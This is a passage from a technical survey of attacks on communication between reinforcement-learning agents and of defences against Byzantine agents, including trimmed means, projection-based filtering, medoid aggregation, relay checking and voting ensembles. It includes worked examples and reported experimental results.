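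Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained a neural network to attack a team by altering one agent's outgoing messages to minimise the team's reward, while the agent went on acting as before. In a game where three predators have to catch six prey, the early alterations were close to random noise and had no obvious effect. After training, they reduced the team's return by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another. Training stopped when the return reached a preset level, so the attacker may have been able to cause larger losses. In a test of a different communication method, the attack reduced the success rate of cars crossing a simple junction from 99.9% to 87.2%. On a harder map the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but with a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either way, this second drop could be chance.

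### Attacking one recipient at a time

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) compared ways of altering the messages that a single agent receives. Their attacker sits between the agents, like the one in an edge attack, and knows the victim's neural network completely. At each step, it decides whether to attack, which agent to attack, which of that agent's incoming messages to change, and how. The squares of the changes to the numbers in a message can add up to at most 1.

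The agents in this study estimate the return $Q(a)$ that each action would bring and take the action with the highest estimate. Earlier attacks typically tried to make the victim take any other action. Suppose it values three actions at 5, 4.9 and −3. Such an attack may succeed by switching the victim to the second action, which costs the team almost nothing. Standen and colleagues therefore measure how bad each action would be:

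$$Q_{\text{diff}}(a) = \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)$$

The three actions score 0, 0.1 and 8. The "maximum" attack pushes the victim towards the highest-scoring action, which does the most damage but may be harder to bring about. The "weighted" attack is a compromise that pushes the victim towards every action in proportion to its score.

To choose its targets, the attacker calculates how sensitive its objective $L$ is to each message. For the message that agent $i$ receives from agent $j$, made up of numbers $m_{ij,1}, m_{ij,2}, \dots$, the sensitivity is

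$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|$$

The attacker picks the agent whose most sensitive messages have the largest total and attacks when this total exceeds a threshold. It then adjusts those messages in 20 small steps, each in the direction that most improves its objective.

The tests used five environments and two communication methods. In the first method, agents share their full observations. In the second, called reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent learns to send one of four signals, each encoded as a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). The table gives the team's average return with no attack and with the maximum attack applied in about three quarters of the steps.

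| Environment | Agents | Shared observations: no attack | Shared observations: attacked | RIAL: no attack | RIAL: attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation to a landmark | 3 | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Predators and prey, four directions | 3 | 42.4 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Predators and prey, with diagonal moves | 3 | 35.6 | 19.4 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Traffic, one junction | Up to 5 | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.08 |
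| Traffic, four junctions | Up to 20 | −28.2 | −177.6 | −25.8 | −26.1 |

In every environment, the attacks greatly lowered the return of teams that shared their observations. The loss was largest in traffic, where one wrong move can cause a collision, which carries a 10-point penalty. Standen and colleagues report that their attacks did the most damage in half of the 30 scenarios, which covered both communication methods and three attack rates. In that half, their attacks improved on existing ones by 42% on average. Choosing messages by sensitivity worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30 scenarios. No single attack was best everywhere. On the four-junction map, for example, an older method of timing the attack brought the return down to −261.1.

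RIAL held up much better, but the limit on the size of the changes probably explains part of this. The signals (1, 1) and (1, −1) are a distance of 2 apart, and the attacker can move a message by at most 1, so it can never turn one valid signal into another. A Byzantine agent could send the wrong signal, so the RIAL results are weak evidence of how a team would cope with a lying member. The results for shared observations may instead overstate the danger, because few real attackers would know the victim's network exactly and none of the teams had any defence.

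### Why a changed message may do no harm

A false message lowers the team's return only if it changes the recipient's action to a worse one. Many of the attacks on RIAL failed because they didn't change the action at all. In the four-junction environment, the maximum attack almost never changed the recipient's action. The recipient also uses its own observations and other messages, and a small alteration may not outweigh them.

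In the traffic tests with shared observations, an attack could change a car's actions without doing much harm to the team. Cars can only stop or go, so changing a car's action always means switching it to the other one. Standen and colleagues tested two older rules for deciding when and whom to attack, and otherwise kept the attack the same. One rule selects for a large difference between the car's highest and lowest estimated returns, and the other uses a ratio of the two. On the four-junction map at the highest attack rate, the difference rule changed 96% of the actions it attacked and lowered the return from −28.2 to −261.1, with an average of 22 collisions. The ratio rule changed every action it attacked, but the return was still −29.2, with an average of 0.17 collisions compared with 0.14 without an attack.

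Timing probably explains this. A car that brakes on an empty road loses a hundredth of a point for each step of delay, while a car that drives on when it should have braked can lose 10 points. On the one-junction map at the lowest attack rate, the difference rule changed only 23% of the actions it attacked but still did more damage than the ratio rule, which again changed every action it attacked, so the proportion of changed actions is a poor guide to the harm done.

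Sometimes an attack helps the team. In the navigation task with shared observations, seven of the eight attacks raised the team's return when they occurred in about a quarter of the steps, in one case from 1.56 to 2.04. If the agents had learned the best possible policy, no change to their actions could have improved the expected return. Standen and colleagues conclude that training had left the agents in a local optimum, where pushing them away from their usual actions could get more of them to the landmark.

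## Filtering messages by discarding extreme values

When a robot averages every message it receives, the sender of the most extreme number moves the result the most. The robot can limit this influence by discarding the most extreme numbers before averaging. This works well when each message is a single number, but much less well when each message is a long list of parameters. Later methods therefore reduce each list to a single number before discarding the extremes.

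### The trimmed mean

The designer chooses H, the largest number of Byzantine agents that the defence should withstand. In each round, an agent takes one parameter at a time and lists its own value and the values its neighbours sent. It discards the H largest and the H smallest values and averages the rest.

In the earlier one-parameter example, the rewards are −3, −1, −4, 0 and −2, and robot 3 holds its parameter at −4. With H = 1, every cooperative robot discards robot 3's value, which is the lowest, and robot 4's, which is the highest. The remaining three robots have rewards of −3, −1 and −2, so the estimate settles at −2 whatever the step size, even if robot 3 sends −4,000 instead of −4.

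The correct value for the four honest robots is −1.5, so the defence isn't exact. It discarded robot 4's honest value along with the false one. But it does limit how far an adversary can pull the average. If a Byzantine agent's value survives the trimming, the robot must have discarded H values at least as large. At most H − 1 of those can have come from other Byzantine agents, so at least one came from an honest agent. The same argument applies at the lower end. Every surviving false value therefore lies between two honest ones, and the robot could have reached the same average by weighting the honest values differently.

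Trimming can also distort the average when nobody is lying. Suppose four robots are standing on their targets with rewards of 0, and robot 5 is ten cells from its own, with a reward of −10. The team-average reward is −2, but with H = 1 the trimmed mean is 0. A team that learned from this estimate would not be penalized for leaving robot 5 stranded. A robot can't distinguish an unusual reward from a lie using the reported values alone. It needs further information, such as copies of the same message forwarded by other robots.

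Researchers first used trimming in decentralised learning with tables, where each entry is an estimate for one situation, and then extended it to critics with shared parameters. Sarkar (2023), in *An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL*, adds trimming to Zhang and colleagues' actor-critic method, assuming that no honest agent has more than a fixed number of adversarial neighbours. The paper offers little evidence that the defence works, since it includes neither a convergence proof nor an experiment.

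### What goes wrong with several parameters

The guarantee that surviving values lie between honest ones holds for each parameter separately. But a prediction depends on several parameters together, and individually plausible parameters can combine to give an implausible prediction.

Figura and colleagues illustrate this with a small example that has two states, $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, and three honest agents, $i = 1, 2, 3$. Agent $i$ receives the reward $i - 4s$, so the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in state 0 and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. The true averages are 2 and −2. Each agent models the average reward as $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 s$, so its features are (1, 0) in state 0 and (1, 1) in state 1. A fourth agent, the adversary, always sends the parameters (5, −10). Everyone hears from everyone, and H = 1.

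The rewards and the attack come from Figura and colleagues. The numbers below come from a separate calculation of the average update, in which every agent applies the trimming to all four values, including its own.

Suppose the honest agents start at (0, 0), the step size is 0.1, and the state and both features equal 1. The agents' errors are −3, −2 and −1, so they send (−0.3, −0.3), (−0.2, −0.2) and (−0.1, −0.1). The adversary sends (5, −10). The filter discards the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. For the first parameter, it discards the adversary's 5 and agent 1's −0.3, and the remaining −0.2 and −0.1 average −0.15. For the second, it discards the adversary's −10 and agent 3's −0.1, and the remaining −0.3 and −0.2 average −0.25. The new parameters, (−0.15, −0.25), are both within the honest range, but every honest agent proposed moving the two parameters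 by the same amount. They differ because the first is an average of values from agents 2 and 3, and the second is an average of values from agents 1 and 2.

This happens in every round. The first parameter responds to an average reward of $2.5 - 4s$ and the second to an average of $1.5 - 4s$. (In state 0, the second feature is 0, so the second parameter doesn't move.) If the team spends a share $p$ of its time in state 1, the estimates stop moving on average when

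$$(1-p)(2.5 - \lambda_1) + p\,(2.5 - 4 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2) = 0$$

$$p\,(1.5 - 4 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2) = 0$$

The second equation gives $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = -2.5$, the prediction for state 1. Substituting this into the first equation with $p = 0.5$ gives $\lambda_1 = 3.5$ and $\lambda_2 = -6$. The team therefore expects an average reward of 3.5 in state 0, where the true average is 2 and no honest agent ever receives more than 3. Both parameters are also outside the range the honest agents would have learned alone, since their first parameters would have been 1, 2 and 3 and their second parameters would all have been −4. Trimming keeps each round's values within the range of that round's honest messages, but those messages start from the current estimate, so the range can drift.

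The estimate stops at 3.5 because, at that point, each visit to state 1 raises the first parameter by the step size and each visit to state 0 lowers it by the same amount. If state 0 is rarer, each visit to it has to lower the parameter by more to balance the visits to state 1. With $p = 0.9$, there are nine visits to state 1 for every visit to state 0, and the same equations give a prediction of 11.5 for state 0 and still −2.5 for state 1. The team's estimate therefore looks reasonable in the state the team visits 90% of the time and is badly wrong in the other. To push the estimate that far, the adversary has to send values more extreme than (5, −10), but (100, −200) is enough.

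Such an overestimate affects the agents' behaviour as well as their predictions. The agents use the reward model to judge their actions, so if they can influence which state comes next, they may steer towards one that is much worse than the model predicts.

Keeping the whole vector of parameters inside the region spanned by the honest vectors, instead of treating each parameter separately, quickly becomes impractical, as Ye, Figura and colleagues point out in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Even when agents only want to agree on the mean of some fixed vectors, the number of reliable agents has to grow in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents multiplied by the length of the vectors. Two neural-network layers of 30 units each already have 900 weights between them, so this approach could require thousands of agents, and few robot teams are that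 large.

### Turning each message into one error

Figura and colleagues avoid the problem by using the fact that every robot already knows the direction of an honest neighbour's update. In any one round, an honest robot with a linear model can move its parameters only in the direction of the current features, which every robot knows because it observes the state and the joint action. The only unknown is how far the neighbour moved, which is a single number.

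For the reward model, write $f_t$ for the features $f(s_t, a_t)$ and $\|f_t\|^2$ for the sum of their squares. In each round, robot $i$ does the following:

1. It computes its own updated parameters $\tilde\lambda^i_t$ and exchanges them with its neighbours, as in the original algorithm.
2. It turns each vector it has, including its own, into an estimated error:

$$\epsilon^{ij}_t = \frac{f_t^\top(\tilde\lambda^j_t - \lambda^i_t)}{\alpha_{v,t}\,\|f_t\|^2}$$

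3. It discards the H largest errors that are above its own error and the H smallest that are below it. If fewer than H errors are above its own, it discards only those, and likewise below. It therefore never discards its own.
4. It takes a weighted average $\epsilon^i_t$ of the errors that remain, with weights that add up to one.
5. It goes back to the parameters it had before the local update and moves them along the shared features:

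$$\lambda^i_{t+1} = \lambda^i_t + \alpha_{v,t}\,\epsilon^i_t\, f_t$$

The critic's update has the same form, with the features $\phi(s_t)$ in place of $f_t$. The policy update doesn't change.

The formula in step 2 undoes the neighbour's local update. An honest neighbour $j$ sends $\tilde\lambda^j_t = \lambda^j_t + \alpha_{v,t}\,\delta^j f_t$, where $\delta^j$ is its prediction error. If both robots started from the same parameters, subtracting $\lambda^i_t$ leaves $\alpha_{v,t}\,\delta^j f_t$, and the rest of the formula turns this back into $\delta^j$. The same calculation lets a robot infer its neighbour's private reward, and the defence depends on that leak. If the robots started from different parameters, the result also includes their disagreement divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.01 and a single feature equal to 1, a disagreement of 0.05 shows up as an error of 5, so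 if a robot's estimate lags behind the others', they may discard its honest messages until the estimates converge.

In the first round of the four-agent example, the three honest vectors convert back to errors of −3, −2 and −1. The adversary's vector (5, −10) becomes (5 − 10)/(0.1 × 2) = −25. Each agent discards the highest and lowest values, −1 and −25, averages the other two to get −2.5, and moves both parameters by 0.1 × (−2.5) = −0.25. The parameters become (−0.25, −0.25). An honest update would also move both by the same amount.

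As before, the agents trim their own values like any others. In the long run, the honest agents effectively learn from an average reward of 2.5 in state 0, where the adversary's error is the highest, and −2.5 in state 1, where it is the lowest. The model fits both values exactly with the parameters (2.5, −5). Both predictions are within the honest range and don't depend on how often each state occurs. The adversary can't improve on this by sending something less extreme. If it imitates an honest reward of $x$ in state 0, where $x$ is between 1 and 3, the agents discard 1 and 3 and average 2 with $x$, getting a result between 1.5 and 2.5.

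The table below also covers a team with a second honest agent whose reward is $2 - 4s$. The true averages are still 2 and −2. The adversary sends (100, −200) throughout, which has the same effect as (5, −10) when the two states are equally common.

| Team | Time spent in state 1 | Trimming each parameter: state 0, state 1 | Trimming errors: state 0, state 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 honest, 1 adversary | 50% | 3.5, −2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
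| 3 honest, 1 adversary | 90% | 11.5, −2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| 4 honest, 1 adversary | 50% | 3.0, −2.3 | 2.3, −2.3 |
| 4 honest, 1 adversary | 90% | 8.3, −2.3 | 2.3, −2.3 |

The extra honest agent reduces the error of both methods, but when state 0 is rare, trimming each parameter still gives a prediction far above any honest reward. The example favours the projection method in one respect, because the model has enough parameters to fit each state separately. A model with a short list of features can't do that for 60 million states, so a distortion in one state also affects the predictions for others.

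### How well connected the team must be

A robot that discards up to 2H messages each round needs enough neighbours that some messages remain. In the earlier line of five robots, each end robot has only one neighbour. With H = 1, an end robot discards its neighbour's value whenever that value differs from its own, so it learns nothing from the team.

Having many neighbours isn't enough to guarantee agreement either. For example, two groups of five robots could be connected so that each robot exchanges parameters with everyone else in its group and with one partner in the other group. All the robots are honest, but the first group's parameters are all 0 and the second group's are all 10. Each robot in the first group receives four 0s and one 10. With H = 1, it discards the 10. Its partner likewise discards the single 0 it receives, so the groups never agree, even though each robot has five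 neighbours.

A property called r-robustness rules this out. A network is r-robust if, for any two disjoint nonempty groups of agents, some agent in one of them hears from at least r agents outside its own group. The network just described is only 1-robust, because no robot in either group of five hears from more than one outsider. The convergence proofs require a (2H + 1)-robust network. Removing up to 2H incoming links from each agent lowers robustness by at most 2H, so the remaining network is at least 1-robust, which means that at least one of any two such groups still hears from outside.

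This condition implies a minimum team size. If N agents are split into two groups as evenly as possible, an agent can hear from at most N/2 agents, rounded up, in the other group. The condition requires that number to be at least 2H + 1, so N must be at least 4H + 1. A team of 4H + 1 is also large enough if everyone hears from everyone. The smaller of any two disjoint groups then has at most 2H members, so each of its members hears from at least 2H + 1 agents outside it. A team therefore needs at least five members to withstand one Byzantine agent, nine for two and thirteen for three, and it may need more if some links are missing.

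The four-agent example doesn't meet the condition, because splitting the team into two pairs leaves each agent with only two outsiders to hear from, and H = 1 requires three. The theorems therefore don't cover this example, although the projection method gives sensible answers in the calculation. The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The five-agent rows of the table do meet the condition, so trimming each parameter doesn't fail there because the team is too small.

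For large teams, the required number of links may be quite modest. Ye and colleagues cite a result on random networks in which any two agents have a link with the same probability. As the network grows, it becomes r-robust at the same threshold,

$$\frac{\ln n + (r-1)\ln\ln n}{n},$$

at which it becomes r-connected, meaning that one would have to remove at least r agents to split it. For 1,000 agents and r = 3, the threshold is about 0.011, or 11 neighbours per agent on average. The result is asymptotic, so this is a rough guide. Real networks, in which robots talk to whoever is nearby, can look more like the two groups of five.

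### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorems cover the projection method with linear critics and reward models. They allow at most H Byzantine agents and require the network to be (2H + 1)-robust at every step. This network condition is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' condition for an honest team, whose network only has to be connected on average. Each Byzantine agent's policy must also eventually stop changing, and the remaining conditions resemble those of the takeover theorem.

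Byzantine agents can send any messages, so they can lie indefinitely and coordinate their lies. The condition on their policies is needed because the critic estimates a return that depends on every agent's behaviour, and its estimate can't converge while that behaviour keeps changing.

Under these conditions, Ye and colleagues prove that the cooperative agents' parameters stay bounded and that, with probability one, the agents reach agreement. The agreed values converge to a bounded neighbourhood of the ideal values, which solve the two equations of the takeover theorem with the cooperative agents' mean reward in place of the adversary's. Those equations depend on every agent's policy, including the Byzantine agents', so the ideal critic still reflects the adversary's behaviour, and the ideal values differ from the attack-free limit.

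The estimates reach only a neighbourhood because trimming changes the weights on the honest agents. In the four-agent example, the three honest agents should ideally have weights of one third each. In state 0, the adversary's high value causes the team to discard agent 1's reward as well, so the weights become 0, ½ and ½. In state 1, they become ½, ½ and 0. The adversary can therefore influence which honest values are discarded, even though its own value never enters the average. Zhang and colleagues' balance condition prevents this kind of bias in an honest team, but trimming violates the condition because robot 1 may discard robot 2's message while robot 2 keeps robot 1's.

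If all the cooperative agents receive the same reward, the weights don't matter. Any weighted average of 2, 2 and 2 is 2, whichever values the agents discard. Ye and colleagues note that the estimates can then converge exactly to the ideal values. This result has limited use, because agents with identical rewards don't need to exchange messages.

Ye and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a neighbourhood of a stationary point of the cooperative agents' objective. A stationary point is a policy that small changes can't improve to first order. The neighbourhood is small if the errors in the critic and the reward model are small. But they acknowledge that in the worst case it is the whole set of policies the algorithm allows, and then the theorem rules out nothing. They also don't prove how quickly the team converges. The theorems show that lies can't push the estimates to arbitrary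 values, which is a large improvement on the takeover result, but they don't show that the team will do its job well.

### Tests on five robots

Figura and colleagues tested the method on teams of five, training each for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps with five random seeds. They compared H = 0, which switches the trimming off, with H = 1 in four scenarios: no adversary, a greedy adversary, a faulty one and a strategic one. Five agents that all hear from one another are the smallest team that meets the theorems' condition for H = 1. The results appear only as learning curves, so the benefit of trimming is hard to quantify.

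The test provides little evidence about harmful actions, because the agents again affected one another only through a penalty for colliding, so an adversary could do little through its actions. A good result for H = 1 would show that the honest agents had ignored the lies in a task that required them to do little more than ignore the adversary.

Ye and colleagues ran a new experiment for the 2024 journal version. They again used five agents, all in contact with one another, and 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, but this time on a ten-by-ten grid with random starting positions and targets. Each agent's reward was minus its distance to its target, with a further −1 if it tried to enter an occupied cell or leave the grid. They compared the cooperative agents' actual return with the return those agents estimated.

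With no adversary, the estimated returns were close to the true returns for both H = 0 and H = 1, so trimming did little harm to the estimates. This may be partly because random targets give every robot the same prospects on average, so the discarded reward doesn't always come from the same robot. A team in which one member had an unusual job would be a harder test.

With a greedy adversary and H = 0, the cooperative agents overestimated their return and pursued the greedy agent's objective, as the takeover theorem would suggest. With H = 1, they estimated their return better and earned more. Against the strategic adversary, also with H = 1, agents that trimmed each parameter separately overestimated the team's reward and failed to learn a good policy. The four-agent example predicts this failure, which appeared here in a much larger model. Agents that used the projection method estimated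 the reward better and learned a better policy.

The agents in this experiment used neural networks, which the theorems don't cover. A neural network's last layer is linear, with the outputs of the earlier layers as its features, so the projection method can handle that layer. But the agents also have to learn the earlier layers together, since otherwise they wouldn't share features. For those layers, Ye and colleagues trimmed each parameter separately. Most of each network therefore had only the weaker defence, trimming, which worked against the adversaries in this test. An attacker that targeted the earlier layers might do better, because it could distort the features the projection depends on.

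Adversaries could do slightly more harm through their actions than in the earlier experiment, because a robot could now block a cell. An adversary standing on another robot's target could keep that robot out for the whole episode. Elsewhere on the 100-cell floor, a robot could usually get around a single obstacle in two extra steps. The theorems require the adversaries' policies to converge, but the experiment did not, which makes the result somewhat stronger evidence. However, neither adversary was set up to send honest messages and cause harm only by blocking.

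### Choosing a whole message instead

Another way to avoid mixing parameters from different agents is to adopt one agent's entire message, such as the medoid, which is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others. In the first round of the four-agent example, the medoid is agent 2's message, (−0.2, −0.2), which equals the honest average only by chance. If three honest agents had rewards of 1, 2 and 9, the medoid would be the message from the agent with 2, although the average is 4. Trimming with H = 1 would also give 2, since it would leave only the middle value.

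Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, study this rule and a smoother version. The soft medoid is a weighted average in which the weight of each vector $x_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \|x_j - x_i\|\Big).$$

A vector far from the others gets very little weight. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the rule becomes the ordinary medoid, and as $T$ grows, it approaches the plain average. Neither rule requires the agents to share features or know one another's step sizes, so both work directly on neural networks and on the policy parameters, which the agents in this study also exchange.

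Discarding extreme values gives a weaker guarantee under attack than the projection method does. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the result stays bounded if honest agents form a majority of the neighbourhood, counting the agent itself. This protects against infinitely large false values, but a bounded result can still be far from the right one, and a careful adversary would keep its values moderate. Their convergence proof assumes no adversary.

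In the experiments, eight agents learned simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure run. The neighbourhoods were small, and half of the agents had only one neighbour each, so a single false message was enough to remove the honest majority. An adversary who knew everything about the algorithm replaced one agent's messages to steer a neighbour towards a harmful policy. Soft-medoid aggregation gave the highest average reward, while the ordinary medoid lost performance under attack. But the adversary had designed its messages to defeat the average and the parameter-by-parameter median, so the experiments did not test either medoid rule against an attack designed for it. They also tested only attacks through messages, because each agent learned in its own copy of the task, where other agents' actions could not affect it.

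## Checking messages by other means

A trimmed mean discards messages with extreme values, so it sometimes discards true ones. If a robot also knew what its neighbours had heard from the same sender, it could compare the copies and detect a single altered one, even if its value wasn't extreme.

### Comparing relayed copies

Two 2026 papers by Lee and Panagou build a defence on this idea. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, from April, applies it to Q-learning, where each robot keeps a table of the estimated long-run cost of every joint action in every state. The second paper, from September, extends it to the consensus-based actor-critic method. In both, neighbours forward one another's messages, and a robot accepts a value as coming from a particular teammate only if enough copies of it match exactly.

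A team of four robots, all linked to one another, is enough to show how this works. Their rewards are −3, −1, −4 and 0, and each has a reward model with one parameter, starting at 0. With a step size of 0.1, their updated parameters are −0.3, −0.1, −0.4 and 0, which average −0.2. Suppose an attacker can alter one transmission per step and changes robot 3's message to robot 1 from −0.4 to 4. Robot 1 then honestly forwards the false value. The other robots hold these copies of robot 3's message:

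| Recipient | Direct copy | Relayed copies | Accepted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot 1 | 4 | −0.4 from robot 2, −0.4 from robot 4 | −0.4 |
| Robot 2 | −0.4 | 4 from robot 1, −0.4 from robot 4 | −0.4 |
| Robot 4 | −0.4 | 4 from robot 1, −0.4 from robot 2 | −0.4 |

Here a robot accepts a value if two copies match, so every robot recovers −0.4 and computes the correct average of −0.2. With a trimmed mean and H = 1, robot 1 would have computed −0.05 and the others −0.2.

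The attacker could instead alter a relay. One relay carries copies of several robots' messages, so the attacker could falsify all of them at once, but only one copy of each message would be false. If it could make two alterations, it could change both the direct copy and one relayed copy to 4, and robot 1 would accept the lie.

### The redundancy condition

The number of alterations a team can withstand depends on how many routes connect its members. Two robots have one route if they are directly linked, plus one for each neighbour they share. In the example, every pair has three routes.

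For an attacker limited to F altered transmissions per step, the September paper requires a number r, greater than 2F, such that

- the pairs with at least r routes connect the whole team, directly or through other such pairs, and
- every other pair has at most r − 2F − 1 routes.

Lee and Panagou call this (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundancy. Each robot accepts a value if it has at least r − F matching copies. The example has r = 3 and F = 1, so the threshold is two.

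If a pair has at least r routes, at least r − F true copies arrive, which is enough for the receiver to accept the value. The attacker can produce at most F matching false copies, which is fewer than the required r − F because r is greater than 2F. If a pair has at most r − 2F − 1 routes, the attacker can add at most F copies, for a total of at most r − F − 1, so neither robot ever accepts a value from the other.

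The condition rules out pairs in between because the attacker could decide whether they accept each other's messages. With r = 3 and F = 1, a pair with two routes would normally have just enough copies. The attacker could alter one copy in one direction, making robot 1 reject robot 2's message while robot 2 still accepted robot 1's. Trimming creates the same kind of imbalance. Without pairs in between, acceptance is always mutual. Each robot gives every accepted message a weight of 1/n, where n is the team size, and keeps the remaining weight for itself. This satisfies the balance condition for an honest team.

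A suitable network is easy to build. The designer picks r robots and links each of them to every other robot. The remaining robots need no other links. The team must have at least r + 1 members, which means four for F = 1 and six for F = 2. In a team of ten, this design uses 24 of the 45 possible links for F = 1 and 35 for F = 2.

Checking whether an existing network qualifies is also easy. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two robots share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying $A$ by itself counts the neighbours each pair shares, so $A^2 + A$ counts the routes of one or two links between them. This takes about n³ operations for n robots, or 125,000 for 50, and a quick search then shows whether the well-connected pairs link the whole team.

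Trimming needs the network to be r-robust, a condition that every pair of non-overlapping groups of robots must meet. Ten robots form 28,501 such pairs, and 50 robots form about 3.6 × 10²³. A single failing pair proves that a network is not r-robust, but confirming that no pair fails may require searching an enormous number of them. Checking r-robustness is coNP-complete, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

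The April paper requires (6F + 1, 0)-redundancy and 3F + 1 matching copies, so F = 1 takes seven routes instead of three. But its F counts attacked links per round, and the attacker can alter both directions of each link, which allows up to 4F altered transmissions over two rounds. The September theorem would need 8F + 1 routes to cover the same attacker, so its smaller constants don't make it less demanding.

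### Recovering the attack-free limit

Once the robots reject every altered message, they run the original algorithm on a network made up of the pairs that accept each other. Lee and Panagou prove that, with linear models and fixed policies, every robot's critic and reward model converge with probability one to the same limit as without an attack, whereas Ye and colleagues' projection method guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of its ideal values. When the policies also change, Lee and Panagou show that they converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning process, which is the usual guarantee for actor-critic methods. The attack can follow any pattern over time, and the links can change, as long as the network meets the redundancy condition at every step.

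Without attacks, the Q-learning version converges to the true optimum, because its table can hold a separate value for every state and action. Lee and Panagou tested it on ten robots that had to complete six tasks in sequence by sending a pair to each. An attacker corrupted one random link per round with values of 10,000, while the robots' starting estimates lay between 0 and 50. With two-hop checking, the robots learned the best pair for all six tasks. With an earlier method that trims extreme values, they chose a different pair for four. This was a hard case for trimming, because only robots sent to a task incur a cost, so an honest report of that cost differs from the other robots' zeros.

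The September paper tests the actor-critic version on ten simulated robots that must form a circle of radius 0.5 around a landmark. In each step, a robot stays put or pushes in one of four directions. Its reward is minus the distance to its assigned place on the circle, with a minimum of −2. The robots used neural networks with a hidden layer of 30 units. Training ran for 10,000 episodes of 35 steps with five random seeds. The attacker altered one or two transmissions on links to robot 1 by adding a positive offset to the parameters. Each offset was scaled to the typical size of the parameters it altered and capped at 1.

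With both F = 1 and F = 2, two-hop checking earned as much reward as the original algorithm did without an attack. The unprotected algorithm, the trimmed mean and the projection method all settled at visibly lower rewards. Lee and Panagou plot the rewards but give no final figures, so the gap is hard to quantify.

The design nearly guarantees this match. Every pair in the test networks had at least r routes, so each robot recovered all nine teammates' true parameters and averaged them equally. The exact-copy check works the same way whatever the numbers represent, so using neural networks didn't weaken it, although the convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks. The test is weaker evidence of how the methods compare in general, because the projection method was built to withstand lying robots as well as altered messages.

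Two-hop checking also requires a lot of communication. A robot linked to all nine others forwards nine parameter lists to each, or 81 in all. In the formation test, each critic's first layer alone had 1,800 weights.

### When the sender lies to everyone

The convergence proof covers only attacks on the links between honest robots. Suppose robot 3 itself sends 4 to everyone in the four-robot example. Each of the others receives three matching copies and accepts the lie, because relaying lets them check what robot 3 sent but not what its reward was. The average becomes 0.9. A trimmed mean with H = 1 would have given −0.05, much closer to the three honest robots' average of −0.13.

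They do stop robot 3 from telling different robots different things. If it sends 4 to robots 1 and 2 but −0.4 to robot 4, all three hold two copies of 4 after exchanging what they received, and they accept it. If it sends three different values, no robot accepts any of them. The same exchange solves the original generals' problem when one of four generals is a traitor. But the robots can still agree on a false value, so a consistent liar can still take over the team's learning.

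The theorem also does not cover an attacker who controls a robot's transmitter, even if the robot is honest. The redundancy condition gives every robot more than 2F neighbours, so changing its message to all of them means altering more than F transmissions. To guard against lying robots too, a team could compare copies first and then trim what remains, but trimming would bring back the bias that the comparison had removed.

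### Voting over subsets of messages

Averaging works for parameters that describe the same model, but it may make no sense for signals that agents have learned to use while carrying out a task. If (1, 1) means "go left" and (1, −1) means "go right", their average, (1, 0), may mean nothing. Instead, the recipient can combine the actions that the messages recommend.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, introduced a defence called the ablated message ensemble. During training, each agent learns to act on its own observations and a random selection of k messages. After training, the agent runs this policy on every selection of k messages and takes the action chosen most often. If actions are continuous, such as a speed, it takes the median of each component.

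With N agents, each one receives N − 1 messages, and the defence allows up to C of them to be false. The winning action has a certificate if its number of votes satisfies

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of selections that contain at least one false message. An action with more votes than that must have a vote from at least one selection containing only true messages. In a team of nine with C = 2 and k = 2, there are 28 pairs of messages, of which 13 include a false one, so an action needs at least 14 votes. The agent can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are false. If the condition always holds, the agent's return can't fall below the lowest return its policy could earn using only selections of true messages.

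Sun and colleagues assume that fewer than half of an agent's incoming messages are false. That assumption alone doesn't certify the result of a vote. If the 15 pairs of true messages split eight to seven between left and right, the 13 pairs that include a false message can win the vote for going straight ahead.

For continuous actions, the certificate requires more than half of the selections to be free of false messages, which the designer can always ensure by choosing a small enough k. It then guarantees that each component of the action lies within the range of values those selections produce. This is reassuring in Sun and colleagues' example, where the values are driving speeds of 40 and 50 mph, but less so when the choice is between passing an obstacle on the left or the right, because the range also includes steering straight into the obstacle.

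The defence also works best when the honest agents have overlapping information. If only one teammate has seen some food, its message appears in seven of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those seven. Raising k gives each vote more information but lets each false message affect more votes. With eight messages and C = 2, the continuous guarantee holds for k = 2 but fails for k = 3.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine agents collecting food and on ten distributors managing stock, and trained an attacker to minimise one agent's reward. With one or two false messages, the method kept that agent's reward close to its level without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate. With three false messages, which the guarantee didn't cover, the ensemble still did better than the undefended agents.

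The certificate holds whether someone altered a message in transit or the sender made it up, so unlike two-hop checking, it covers a lying teammate. But it compares the chosen action only with what the agent's own policy would do on true messages, and that policy may be poor.

### Checking a message against one's own observations

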